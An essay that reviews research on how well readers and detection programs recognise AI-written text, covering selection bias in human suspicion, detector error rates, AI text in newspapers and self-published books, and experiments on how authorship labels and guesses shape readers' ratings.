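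When the truth comes out, it is usually because someone made an accusation. A wrongly accused student may produce earlier drafts, but a student who got away with using AI has no reason to mention it. If the reader in the example were a teacher who reported every suspicion, they might learn of some of the 59 false alarms but would probably never hear of the 88 misses. They could also fail to recognize false alarms by refusing to believe the students' denials.

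Without reliable answers, people can keep relying on cues that contradict each other. More than 90% of the students in Morgenstern and colleagues' survey thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. Some took errors as a sign of AI, while others took the absence of errors as one. One student said AI writing had both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. Anyone who accepts both signs can find a reason to suspect almost any text.

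*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that readers notice some real features of AI text but also rely on mistaken cues, which impair their judgment. Reading more does not necessarily help them separate the real cues from the mistaken ones. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites a study by Chein and colleagues in which people with more exposure to mixed human and AI content online were no better at telling the two kinds of content apart. The Czech readers described earlier did improve, but they learned the right answer after every pair.

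Sharing cues does not solve the problem either. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of signs of AI writing, based partly on what they have noticed while tagging pages, and other editors then cite the list to justify new tags. If some kind of AI text has never aroused suspicion, its traits are unlikely to be on the list. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags that Morgenstern and colleagues studied, so a few people's habits may have had a large influence. Agreement between two editors who use the same list is also weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

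People who use chatbots are in a better position to judge AI text because they know where every answer came from. Their sample doesn't depend on spotting AI text, so it includes the good answers along with the bad. If they find most of the answers tedious, the toupee fallacy can't explain that. Another commenter in the LessWrong exchange suggested a test based on this, in which people start using an unfamiliar model and track how well they recognise its writing and which of its habits they come to dislike.

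But this sample contains only unedited answers to one person's prompts, whereas the AI text that others publish may have gone through several drafts. People may also judge the answers differently because they know a machine wrote them. And chatbot answers don't show how often human writers use the same phrases, so experience with chatbots can raise a reader's hit rate without showing how often they mistake human writing for AI text.

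### What the argument does not show

The editor replied to the commenter that much of the AI writing they saw, online and at work, was bad, and that the people responsible did not seem to realise it. The editor accepted that skilled users might exist and even far outnumber the clumsy ones. They doubted it, but admitted that this doubt might be a prejudice that evidence could no longer change.

An editor who keeps receiving bad AI drafts can sensibly warn people against sending them, without knowing what AI text is like on average. The selection effect distorts estimates of the share of AI texts that are bad, but it doesn't reduce the number of bad ones. In the example, the 96 poor AI texts that the reader caught are still poor, however many good ones the reader missed.

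A reader deciding whether to continue with a text that looks AI-written can also use the biased figure, since 84% of such texts in the example are poor. But it would be a mistake to apply that figure to a text only because its author has disclosed using AI. If all the AI texts were labelled, 60% of them would be poor.

Unnoticed AI text could also be poor. The example assumes that most of the 88 AI texts the reader missed were good. If all 88 were poor, and correspondingly fewer of the human texts were, the reader would still find 84% of the supposed AI texts poor and 26% of the supposed human ones. But 92% of all AI texts would now be poor, so the noticed ones would make AI look slightly better than it is. If all 88 were good, 48% of all AI texts would be poor. The reader cannot tell these cases apart without learning who wrote the texts.

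An AI-written report that passes for human writing can still be wrong or useless. The comparisons with toupees and MP3s make this easy to overlook, because a toupee that nobody notices has succeeded, and an MP3 that sounds the same as the original recording is just as good for the listener. The editor's complaint about clear prose supports the same point. If a language model can make a vague idea sound well considered, some of the emptiest AI texts may also be among the hardest to notice.

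A low detection rate shows that professors don't always catch AI essays, but it doesn't measure how good the essays are. Rempe-Hiam's column goes too far when it compares AI text to toupees and calls them "pretty phenomenal" because professors at a British university missed nearly all the AI work in an experiment.

The entry also suggests a remedy, which is to examine hair that looks real and find out how much of it is fake. For AI text, this means choosing texts by some method other than a reader's suspicion. Blind tests do this, and so can detection programs, although they also miss some AI text. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used such a program in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* and found that LinkedIn posts with more signs of AI drew slightly more reactions and comments than the same people's other posts. Reactions and comments measure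 engagement, not quality.

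## What happens to AI text that nobody notices

Detection programs let researchers study AI text without relying on readers' suspicions. Researchers can collect articles or books by a fixed rule, run a program over all of them, and look at the sales or ratings of the flagged ones. But like readers, detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. They also create their own selection effect, because they detect some kinds of AI text more easily than others.

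### How often detectors are wrong

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and on counterparts to each passage written by four language models. On medium and long passages, the commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

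The open-source program, trained on output from the much older GPT-2, did little better than guessing on most kinds of text. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the same research, reports that open-source detection mislabeled up to 78% of human text as AI. Even the commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, as Chicago Booth notes, so results for articles and books may not hold for short comments.

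Jabarian and Imas expect such results to change as models, detectors and users adapt. The research group Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, although with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction.

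The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When these models wrote from a prompt of a few words, no detector missed more than two of 297 passages. When they imitated an author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The miss rates for imitated scientific writing were 24% to 29%. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses, which accounts for some of the misses by Pangram and GPTZero.

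Further training can make AI text much harder to detect than a prompt can. Dibia cites a study of literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of the output from ordinary prompts but only 3% from a model further trained on one author's works. Wageman seems to summarise the same experiment, in which readers preferred the specially trained model's writing to that of creative writing students. If so, detectors miss some of the AI prose that readers like best, and the texts they flag may make AI writing look worse than it is. The size of this bias depends on how many people train models this way, which nobody has measured.

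### AI text in newspapers

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Some of these researchers also ran the earlier experiment with expert readers. Pangram classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, or 9.1% in total. A mixed verdict doesn't show whether the reporter used AI to draft whole paragraphs or to polish existing ones.

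Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. It also flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. When the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, translation was far more likely to hide AI text from Pangram than to make it flag human text, so machine translation of human articles seems unlikely to explain the high rate.

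The researchers then checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed any use of AI, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. False alarms cannot explain the lack of disclosure, because Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, a rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, only about two of the 200 articles would be human-written.

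A separate collection of 44,803 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* shows that AI text also reaches the most prestigious papers. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of their opinion pieces but only 0.71% of their other articles. Most of the flagged pieces were mixed, and they came mainly from guests such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5%. Editors presumably read every piece before publishing it, but they may have known about the AI use or not minded it, so the figures don't measure how often editors fail to notice it.

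Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker. The researchers also ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave a different label to 108 of the AI-labelled articles and 10 of the human-labelled ones. These differences are a reason to treat 9.1% as an estimate, though they do not show which program was right.

### Correcting the flag rate

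The share of texts that a judge flags is not the same as the share that are AI. With p again for the true share:

flag rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives:

p = (flag rate − F) / (H − F)

For the newspapers, the flag rate is .091 and F is about .001. If Pangram detects 99% of AI articles, p is .090/.989, or 9.1%, which is the same as the flag rate after rounding. The estimate rises to 10% if Pangram detects 90% of them, as in Epoch AI's imitation test, and to 12% if it detects 75%, as for imitated scientific writing. So if "AI text" includes the mixed articles, the original figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

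False alarms matter more when flags are rare. Among the non-opinion articles in the three national papers, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would account for about one in seven flags. After correction for false alarms, opinion pieces would be about seven times as likely as other articles to contain AI text, instead of 6.4 times.

The same formula is useless with weak human readers. This table compares what a good detector would flag with what the non-experts in the earlier reading experiment would flag:

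| True share of AI text | Flagged by a detector (H = .99, F = .001) | Flagged by non-experts (H = .567, F = .517) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 51.7% |
| 9% | 9.0% | 52.2% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 54.2% |
| 100% | 99.0% | 56.7% |

Because the readers' two rates, H and F, are only five points apart, a one-point error in their flag rate changes the estimate of p by 20 points. A survey would need about 150,000 independent judgments to estimate p to within five points, even if H and F were known exactly, and they are not. If the readers flagged 52.2% of texts, p would be 10% with the false-alarm rate in the table, but −7% with the 52.5% that the same paper gives elsewhere. If a reader cannot tell the texts apart, H equals F and the formula divides by zero.

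### How AI books sell

Sales records can show how well AI text sells when most readers have no label to go by. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,419 novels and other genre fiction self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They chose the books at random within genres and ran the full text of each through Pangram. None of the books had a label saying whether it contained AI text.

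The researchers divided each book into passages and counted those that Pangram did not label as human. They called a book's AI text substantial if these made up more than 25% of its passages. The table gives each group's share of the books and of their sales up to 90 days after release.

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
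| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text sold a little over half as many copies as the average book with none. Such books were also scarcer among the bestsellers, making up 10% of the top 5%. But some did very well, and the highest-earning one brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 sales in its first year.

AI books' share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then they made up 31% of the new entrants to the top 25 in each genre, a ranking Chakrabarty and colleagues built from the sampled books. Part of this growth comes from there being more AI books on sale, so it does not prove that the average AI book became more appealing.

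The group with up to 25% AI text is harder to interpret, because a long book gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. If Pangram's reported false-alarm rate of 0.04% applied to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of entirely human-written novels would have at least one flagged passage. Hardly any would reach 25% through false alarms alone, so the figures for substantial AI text are more reliable.

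The sample also leaves out books that hardly sold, because Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded any title that never ranked better than 1.5 million on Amazon. If AI books are more likely to fail completely, the exclusion makes them look more successful than they are.

### Lower ratings, and who gets them

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 Amazon ebooks from 2020 to 2025, both fiction and non-fiction, including unsuccessful books. The estimated share with AI text was close to zero until 2022 and more than half in 2025. The 2025 share is much higher than in the sample of novels, probably because this sample includes non-fiction such as travel guides, where AI text is common, and books that almost nobody buys.

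Flagged books averaged 4.22 stars and 5.9 ratings each, compared with 4.46 stars and 81.9 ratings for the others. Comparing the number of ratings is unfair to AI books, since many of the human ones had been on sale for years longer. After allowing for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that an AI book gets about 61% fewer ratings. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

Books from 2023 that contained AI text received about 89% fewer ratings than those without it, but much of this gap comes from who uses AI. In eight smaller categories, AI text appeared in more than 40% of the books by authors who had first published after 2022, but in only about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, those whose earlier books had been less successful used AI more. When books were compared with others by the same author, the gap was about 35%. Even this smaller gap may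 not be entirely due to the writing, since authors might use AI for the projects they care about least.

Neither sales nor star ratings measure quality directly. People buy a book before reading most of it, so sales also depend on the cover, the price, the advertising and the author's following. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever induces people to buy, which is reasonable for estimating the value of books to consumers, but critics mean something else by the word. A later version of the paper is titled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), and "usage" better describes what the number of ratings measures.

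Star ratings come from people who chose a book, expected to like it and bothered to rate it. Many AI books have few ratings or none, and those with none have no average. Raters also know or guess things about the author, and someone who suspects AI may take off a star for that reason alone. Part of the gap of about a quarter of a star may therefore come from AI text that readers did notice.

### What critical reviews add

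Of the 863 critical Amazon reviews in Dibia's dataset, 38 (4.4%) alleged or suggested AI authorship without anyone asking the reviewers about it. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that figure rests on only 13 reviews of three books. In the other seven categories, it ranged from 0.8% for American history to 5.7% for gardening.

These reviewers complained more than other critical reviewers about shallow content and poor presentation, and less about things like misleading titles. Their evidence was often weak. Of the 36 accusations that Dibia could classify, seven gave no reason and another seven relied mainly on shallow content, which does not prove AI use. Only seven relied mainly on more concrete evidence, such as AI-made pictures or an author who did not seem to exist. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than books from established publishers. They may well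 contain more AI text, but Dibia could not check this independently.

Dibia also collected 714 five-star reviews but did not score them for suspicion, so readers who suspected AI and still liked the book are missing. The results compare unhappy readers who suspected AI with other unhappy readers, and cannot show whether suspicion makes people unhappy. One-star reviews, where accusations were more common, made up about half of the sample by design, so the share of critical reviewers in general who mention AI is probably lower than 4.4%.

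Among the bestsellers sampled, suspicion did not seem to hurt a book's position. Books with at least one accusation had a median rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7.0 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample would not include any book that accusations had driven off the bestseller list.

### How good the unnoticed text is

These articles and books so rarely disclosed AI use that readers had to rely mainly on their own judgment, which is poor in most people. A large amount of AI text has therefore very probably passed as human, although a detector's flag does not prove that readers noticed nothing, since most people who suspect a text never say so. Some of this text succeeds, so AI writing is not always bad or unwanted. On average, though, the flagged books sell less and get lower ratings, which suggests that the AI text readers miss is not generally excellent.

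Detector errors are unlikely to reverse that conclusion. If Pangram missed 10% of the AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, and those averaged 4.46 stars, the same as the books it classed as human, the average for all AI books would rise only from 4.22 to 4.24. If it missed half, the average would be 4.34, still below the human figure. The missed books would close the gap only if they were numerous and rated higher than the human ones. That is possible if many authors use specially trained models, but there is no evidence of it yet.

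Fact-checking newspaper articles measures one kind of quality, accuracy, more directly. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human. They found at least one made-up or wrong claim, such as an invented quotation or a false statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. Some of the difference may be because the small papers that use AI most probably have fewer people to check facts. All 41 AI articles had still appeared in print or online as ordinary news.

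## Whether readers like a text because they think a human wrote it

A blind test hides the author's name, but readers can still guess who wrote the text, and their guesses may affect their choices, as Wageman's did in the *New York Times* quiz. If many readers choose this way, a blind preference test partly measures their guesses. But readers could also guess "AI" because they already dislike a text.

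In *LLM or Human?*, readers gave their best ratings to research abstracts that a language model had edited. Yet they rated an abstract more favourably when they believed a person had written it. The researchers interpret this to mean that the belief affected the ratings. But the readers who had to guess who wrote the abstracts formed their beliefs while reading them, so the quality they saw may have shaped their guesses.

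### Porter and Machery's poems

The best-known evidence comes from a poetry study by Porter and Machery. They chose five fairly short and not very famous poems by each of ten poets, including Geoffrey Chaucer, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath. As Davis describes, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five results, good or bad. In their first experiment, 1,634 people each read five poems by one named poet and five imitations, in random order, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time. According to the publisher's press release, the five poems that readers were least likely to call human were all by real poets.

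In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, five of them by AI, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Porter and Machery told one group that poets had written all the poems, told another that an AI program had, and told a third nothing about who wrote them. The 230 people in the third group rated each poem and then guessed whether a person or AI had written it. On a seven-point scale of how good the poems were, they gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. They guessed that AI had written 39% of the AI poems and 45% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.15.

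Porter and Machery attribute both results to the simplicity of the AI poems. Readers without much experience of poetry understand these poems more easily and so enjoy them more. Because they expect to prefer human poetry, they take their enjoyment as a sign of a human author, and they mistake the complexity of human poems for a machine's incoherence. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year at most, but the more experienced readers did no better.

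Davis accepts this explanation but objects to calling the poems indistinguishable. A simple rule correctly sorts about 88% of the AI poems and about 88% of the human ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3. The rule labels a poem AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. Davis expects readers would score very high after seeing five labelled examples of each kind. The choice of poets probably mattered too, since Tennyson, Kipling or Frost might have pleased these readers more than Eliot and Plath did.

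People preferred easy poems long before they could suspect that a machine had written them. Davis recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without naming the poets. Some students praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same pattern from a Czech experiment with a newer model, GPT-4.5. In it, 126 people read stanzas from Czech poems and the model's continuations of the same poems. They guessed the author correctly 45.8% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much they liked each stanza, they rated the AI stanzas 2.0 and the human stanzas 1.4. But they rated stanzas they believed a human had written 2.3, and those they believed AI had written only 1.0.

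The Czech readers guessed authorship least accurately where the AI text was easier to make sense of than the human text. With modern free verse, they rated the AI stanzas as making much more sense than the human ones, and only 40.2% of their guesses were right. With nonsense verse, they rated both kinds about equally low for sense, and 51.4% of their guesses were right. This fits Porter and Machery's explanation, though the comparison rests on only 16 pairs of stanzas. Marklová and colleagues write at one point that bias about authorship drives evaluation, but they also say, more cautiously, that they cannot tell from their data which came first.

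### Favourites in an online art test

Chen and colleagues reanalysed Porter and Machery's second experiment together with a much larger set of judgments about pictures, from an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. In the test, 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were by AI, and could name their favourite at the end. Their analysis of this test covers the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had judged that picture.

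These people called their favourite picture human 76.6% of the time, while everyone else called the same pictures human 54.6% of the time. That comparison could mislead if people who often say "human" also tend to choose certain pictures, so Chen and colleagues used a fixed-effects comparison, which adjusts for how often each person says "human" and how often people say it about each picture. Suppose half of all answers are "human", one person gives that answer 10 percentage points more often than average, and one picture gets it 5 points more often than average. We would then expect that person to call that picture human about 65% of the time. People called their favourites human 22.1 percentage points more often than this method predicts.

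The difference was positive for all 50 pictures and nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4 points). It was 22.6 points among people who had never seen any of the pictures before, so recognising famous paintings does not explain it. AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged, so liking a picture was no sign that a human had made it.

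Chen and colleagues treat "human" as the signal. With "AI" as the signal, their figures are:

| Who judged the pictures | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose them as favourites | 32% | 13% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Everyone else | 54% | 35% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

People were much more reluctant to say that AI had written a text when it was their favourite (the criterion was 0.66 higher), but only slightly better at telling whether it had (d′ was 0.16 higher). These figures are for the whole group, since each person had only one favourite.

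The art test has two weaknesses as evidence about reading. Its participants were readers of one blog who chose to take a test of pictures, and they named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen only among those they had already called human. The poetry data avoid both problems, because participants rated each poem before guessing its author. For each extra point a reader gave a poem on the seven-point scale, the chance that they would call it human was 11.5 percentage points higher, after the same allowance for differences between readers and between poems. The figure was almost the same for AI poems (11.7) and human poems (11.4).

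### If the guess comes first

Read argues that people who take "AI or human" quizzes first guess from the style which text a person wrote, then prefer that one. If so, a preference quiz actually tests whether readers' ideas about AI style are correct.

Read's account implies that changing the stated author should change the rating, and it does. Porter and Machery told two groups who had supposedly written the poems, and poems attributed to a named poet scored 0.81 points higher than poems attributed to an AI program. The account also implies that the link between liking a work and guessing that a human made it should be strongest among people who dislike AI work. In the art test, people with the lowest opinion of AI art said a human had made their favourite work 24.8 points more often than expected, compared with 16.6 points for those with the highest opinion.

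Tastes should also change as people's ideas about AI style change. Read notes that many people are now suspicious of em dashes, which used to be normal in good prose, and suggests that readers may come to prefer clumsier writing because it seems human. If so, the same texts could get different blind ratings in a few years.

Even so, guesses explain very little of the preference for AI poems. Let b be the number of points a reader adds for believing that a person wrote a text. The guesses then add this much to the average rating of AI texts relative to human ones:

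b · (share of AI texts believed human − share of human texts believed human)

In the group that had to guess, readers rated poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they thought were AI-written, after allowing for differences between readers and between poems. They took 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems for human. If belief caused the whole 0.89-point difference, their guesses added 0.89 × 0.06, or about 0.05 points, to their 1.12-point preference for the AI poems. Even if they had misjudged every poem, the guesses would have added only 0.89 points. The same calculation for the Czech poems attributes to guesses about 0.1 of the 0.6 points by which readers preferred the AI stanzas. Most of the preference must therefore have another source, most likely the simplicity of the AI poems.

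Readers' guesses about authorship would matter far more if they were good at recognising AI text. Russell and colleagues' experts judged only about 7% of AI articles to be human-written, compared with 97% of human articles. If believing in a human author raised their ratings by 0.81 points, AI text would lose about 0.7 points relative to human text even without labels, so a blind test would give nearly the same result as a labelled one. Blind ratings from people who cannot recognise AI text are less affected by attitudes to AI, though these people may be less perceptive judges of writing.

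### If the liking comes first

Porter and Machery suggest the opposite order, in which readers first like a poem and then conclude that a person wrote it, perhaps because they think only a human could have written something so moving. If that is right, readers who like a poem more should be more likely to guess "human", even if they have nothing against AI art. The 16.6 points among AI art's greatest admirers fit that prediction, although some of them may still value human authorship.

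People who know how good AI work can be should rely less on this inference. Among the 63 people in the art test who described AI art as their job or greatest passion, the difference was only 7.4 points. The group is small, but the gap between them and everyone else is unlikely to be due to chance.

This order could also explain why readers did worse than chance with the poems. They liked the AI poems 1.12 points more, and each extra point of liking went with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance of a "human" guess. If that relationship also holds between the two sets of poems, liking made readers call the AI poems human about 13 percentage points more often, relative to the human poems. The actual difference was 6 percentage points. Had readers liked both sets equally, they would have called the AI poems human about 7 percentage points less often than the human poems and been right about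 53 or 54% of the time. Liking could therefore have moved their accuracy from slightly above chance to slightly below it, but their guesses could not have produced most of the liking.

Some people gave their enjoyment as a reason for their answer. Chen and colleagues searched written explanations for words about merit, such as beauty, emotion or meaning. People who used these words had answered "human" 80% of the time for pictures and 90% of the time for poems. When they used words like "generic" or "soulless" instead, the figures were 22% and 7%. But only 1.7% of the explanations for pictures and 8.5% of those for poems mentioned merit. Readers may rely on their enjoyment without noticing, but these explanations can't confirm that.

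### If neither causes the other

Liking and guessed authorship could also have a common cause, such as how easily someone understands a text. The earlier Czech experiment with prose showed that readers tend to take the more readable of two passages for the human one. They may also enjoy it more, without either judgment influencing the other. The fixed-effects comparison cannot rule this out, because it adjusts for how clear a poem is to readers in general but not for how well each reader understood that poem. If understanding is the common cause, the link should largely disappear among readers who understood a poem equally well.

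A fourth possibility is that people try to give consistent answers. Someone who has just praised a poem may be reluctant to say a machine wrote it, and someone who has just said a machine wrote a poem may be reluctant to praise it. If so, the link between liking a poem and thinking a human wrote it should appear whichever question comes first, and it should weaken if people have time to forget their first answer.

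In *Putting the Art in Artificial*, Chamberlain and colleagues showed 65 people 60 pictures, half of them computer-generated by older methods. They randomly assigned people either to sort all the pictures into computer-generated and man-made before rating how attractive they were, or to do the rating first. Both groups gave lower ratings to the pictures they thought were computer-generated, and the order made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected these lower ratings only from the group that sorted first.

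The result shows that people's liking can match their guesses even when they have not stated a guess first. Chamberlain and colleagues suggest that visual features may have influenced both judgments, or that people liked a picture first and then assumed a human had made it. A wish to be consistent seems a less likely explanation here than in the poetry experiment, because participants would have had to remember up to 60 earlier answers to match them. But the study does not rule out Read's account, because people can suspect that a machine made a picture before anyone asks them. With only 65 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of question order.

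### How to separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the text the same and change either what readers believe or how much they enjoy it. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Does a false label change liking? | Does extra enjoyment from another source change the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief raises liking | Yes | No |
| Readers take liking as evidence | No | Yes, unless they notice the other source |
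| A common cause affects both | No | No |
| Readers keep their answers consistent | No | Only if they rate the text before guessing |

Labels change ratings, so what readers believe about who wrote a text has some effect on how much they like it. Nobody has yet shown whether liking a text also affects that belief. Chen and colleagues propose a test based on older research into moods. In that research, people in a good mood said they were more satisfied with life in general, but the effect faded when a researcher pointed out what had caused the mood.

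A similar experiment with poems could play pleasant music to some readers. If they take their enjoyment as evidence that a human wrote the poem, they should guess "human" more often, and reminding them about the music just before they guess should cancel the effect. The experiment should also have some readers guess without rating anything, so that they have no earlier answer to match. The reminder might also distract people or change how they read, so Chen and colleagues recommend a control group that gets a different kind of interruption.

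### Expert writers and fine-tuned models

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) also found that readers' preferences can reverse when the AI text changes. This appears to be the study of creative writing students that Wageman describes. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes and asked them to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and details of what should happen in the passage.

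For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, in this case on one author's complete works. They left out the passage on which the writing task was based. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing who had written which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage:

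| Readers | Better written, prompted AI | Better written, fine-tuned AI | Closer to the author's style, prompted AI | Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 27% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results for prompted AI as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger, and describe the experts' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold. Their ratio divides the odds that a reader chooses the AI passage by the odds that the reader chooses the human one. When there are only two passages, this equals the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the human one a little under three times as often.

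Read's account could explain much of the experts' change of mind. They may have recognised the prompted passages as AI and marked them down for it, then failed to recognise the fine-tuned ones. The detection program Pangram likewise flagged nearly all the prompted passages but hardly any of the fine-tuned ones. The experts were also less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like, but the general readers were not.

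But if AI text stopped being penalized for seeming artificial, that alone would not put it ahead of human text. The experts chose the passages from fine-tuned AI 58% of the time, so they must have found them better than the human ones or mistaken the human ones for AI. The main results include no guesses about authorship, so they cannot show whether the experts made such mistakes or whether readers take liking a text as evidence that a human wrote it.

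A common cause is at least as plausible an explanation for the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices. Clichés make writing worse and also make it easier to recognise as AI, and the fine-tuned models used fewer of them. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés account for about 16% of the link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. That leaves most of the original link unexplained, and the later figure is hard to interpret because few fine-tuned passages had high scores.

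The reasons readers gave were more about the writing than its author. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion analysis with the same experts, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. These reasons suggest the two groups value different things in a text. They don't rule out that suspicion of AI influenced the readers' choices, since a reader who suspects AI may still justify a choice by pointing to the imagery.

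Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred some AI passages. Some were shocked, and many no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing, so they had probably not recognised those passages as AI when they chose them. Learning who wrote the passages came too late to affect their choices, but it led some to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of for its beauty.

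The comparison is also limited because the fine-tuned passages came from one model and covered only 30 of the 50 authors, with a single AI passage for each. A more direct test would keep the prompted passages and tell some experts, falsely, that people had written both passages in every pair. If those experts still chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, they would be objecting to the writing, whereas a rise towards half would mean that much of the original objection was to suspected AI authorship.

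## What a label saying "AI" does to ratings

To separate the effect of a text from the effect of its label, researchers have to vary both. They can take human texts and AI texts and tell half the readers of each kind that a person wrote the text and the other half that AI did. This is a two-by-two design, with the true author on one side and the stated author on the other. Suppose readers use a seven-point scale and give these invented average ratings:

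| True author | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| AI | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Average | 5.3 | 4.6 | |

The row averages show that the human texts score 0.3 points higher than the AI texts when the labels are balanced. The column averages show that an AI label lowers ratings by 0.7 points. The two effects interact, because the label lowers ratings by 1.0 point for human texts and only 0.4 for AI texts. In this example, readers who believe AI wrote everything rate the two kinds of text the same.

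If every label were true, readers would compare the 5.6 with the 4.6, and that one-point gap would combine the difference between the texts with the effect of the label. A study that used only AI texts would have only the second row of data and would find a label effect of 0.4, while one that used only human texts would find an effect of 1.0. The results would seem to conflict, and neither study could show which texts were better.

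*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that experiments on AI labels usually keep the true source constant, which limits what they can show.

### An experiment with swapped labels

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) put true and false labels on human and AI texts. They chose 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For each passage, they asked GPT-4 to rewrite a plain version of the story, using a short instruction such as to make it science fiction. They removed obvious chatbot phrases from the outputs but did not select the best outputs.

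Each of 556 people compared five pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw true labels and some saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage:

| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

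Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models favoured the passage with the human label. Averaged across the true and swapped conditions, which cancels out the effect of the labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time, almost the same as without labels. True labels hid this slight preference for GPT-4's versions.

The 13.7 points overstate a label's effect on a single text, because each swap put a human label on GPT-4's passage and an AI label on Queneau's. Since both labels always changed together, the experiment also cannot show whether an AI label hurts human or AI texts more. The human label named Queneau, so some readers may have deferred to a famous author. Haverals and Martin got a similar result with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested those only with AI models as judges.

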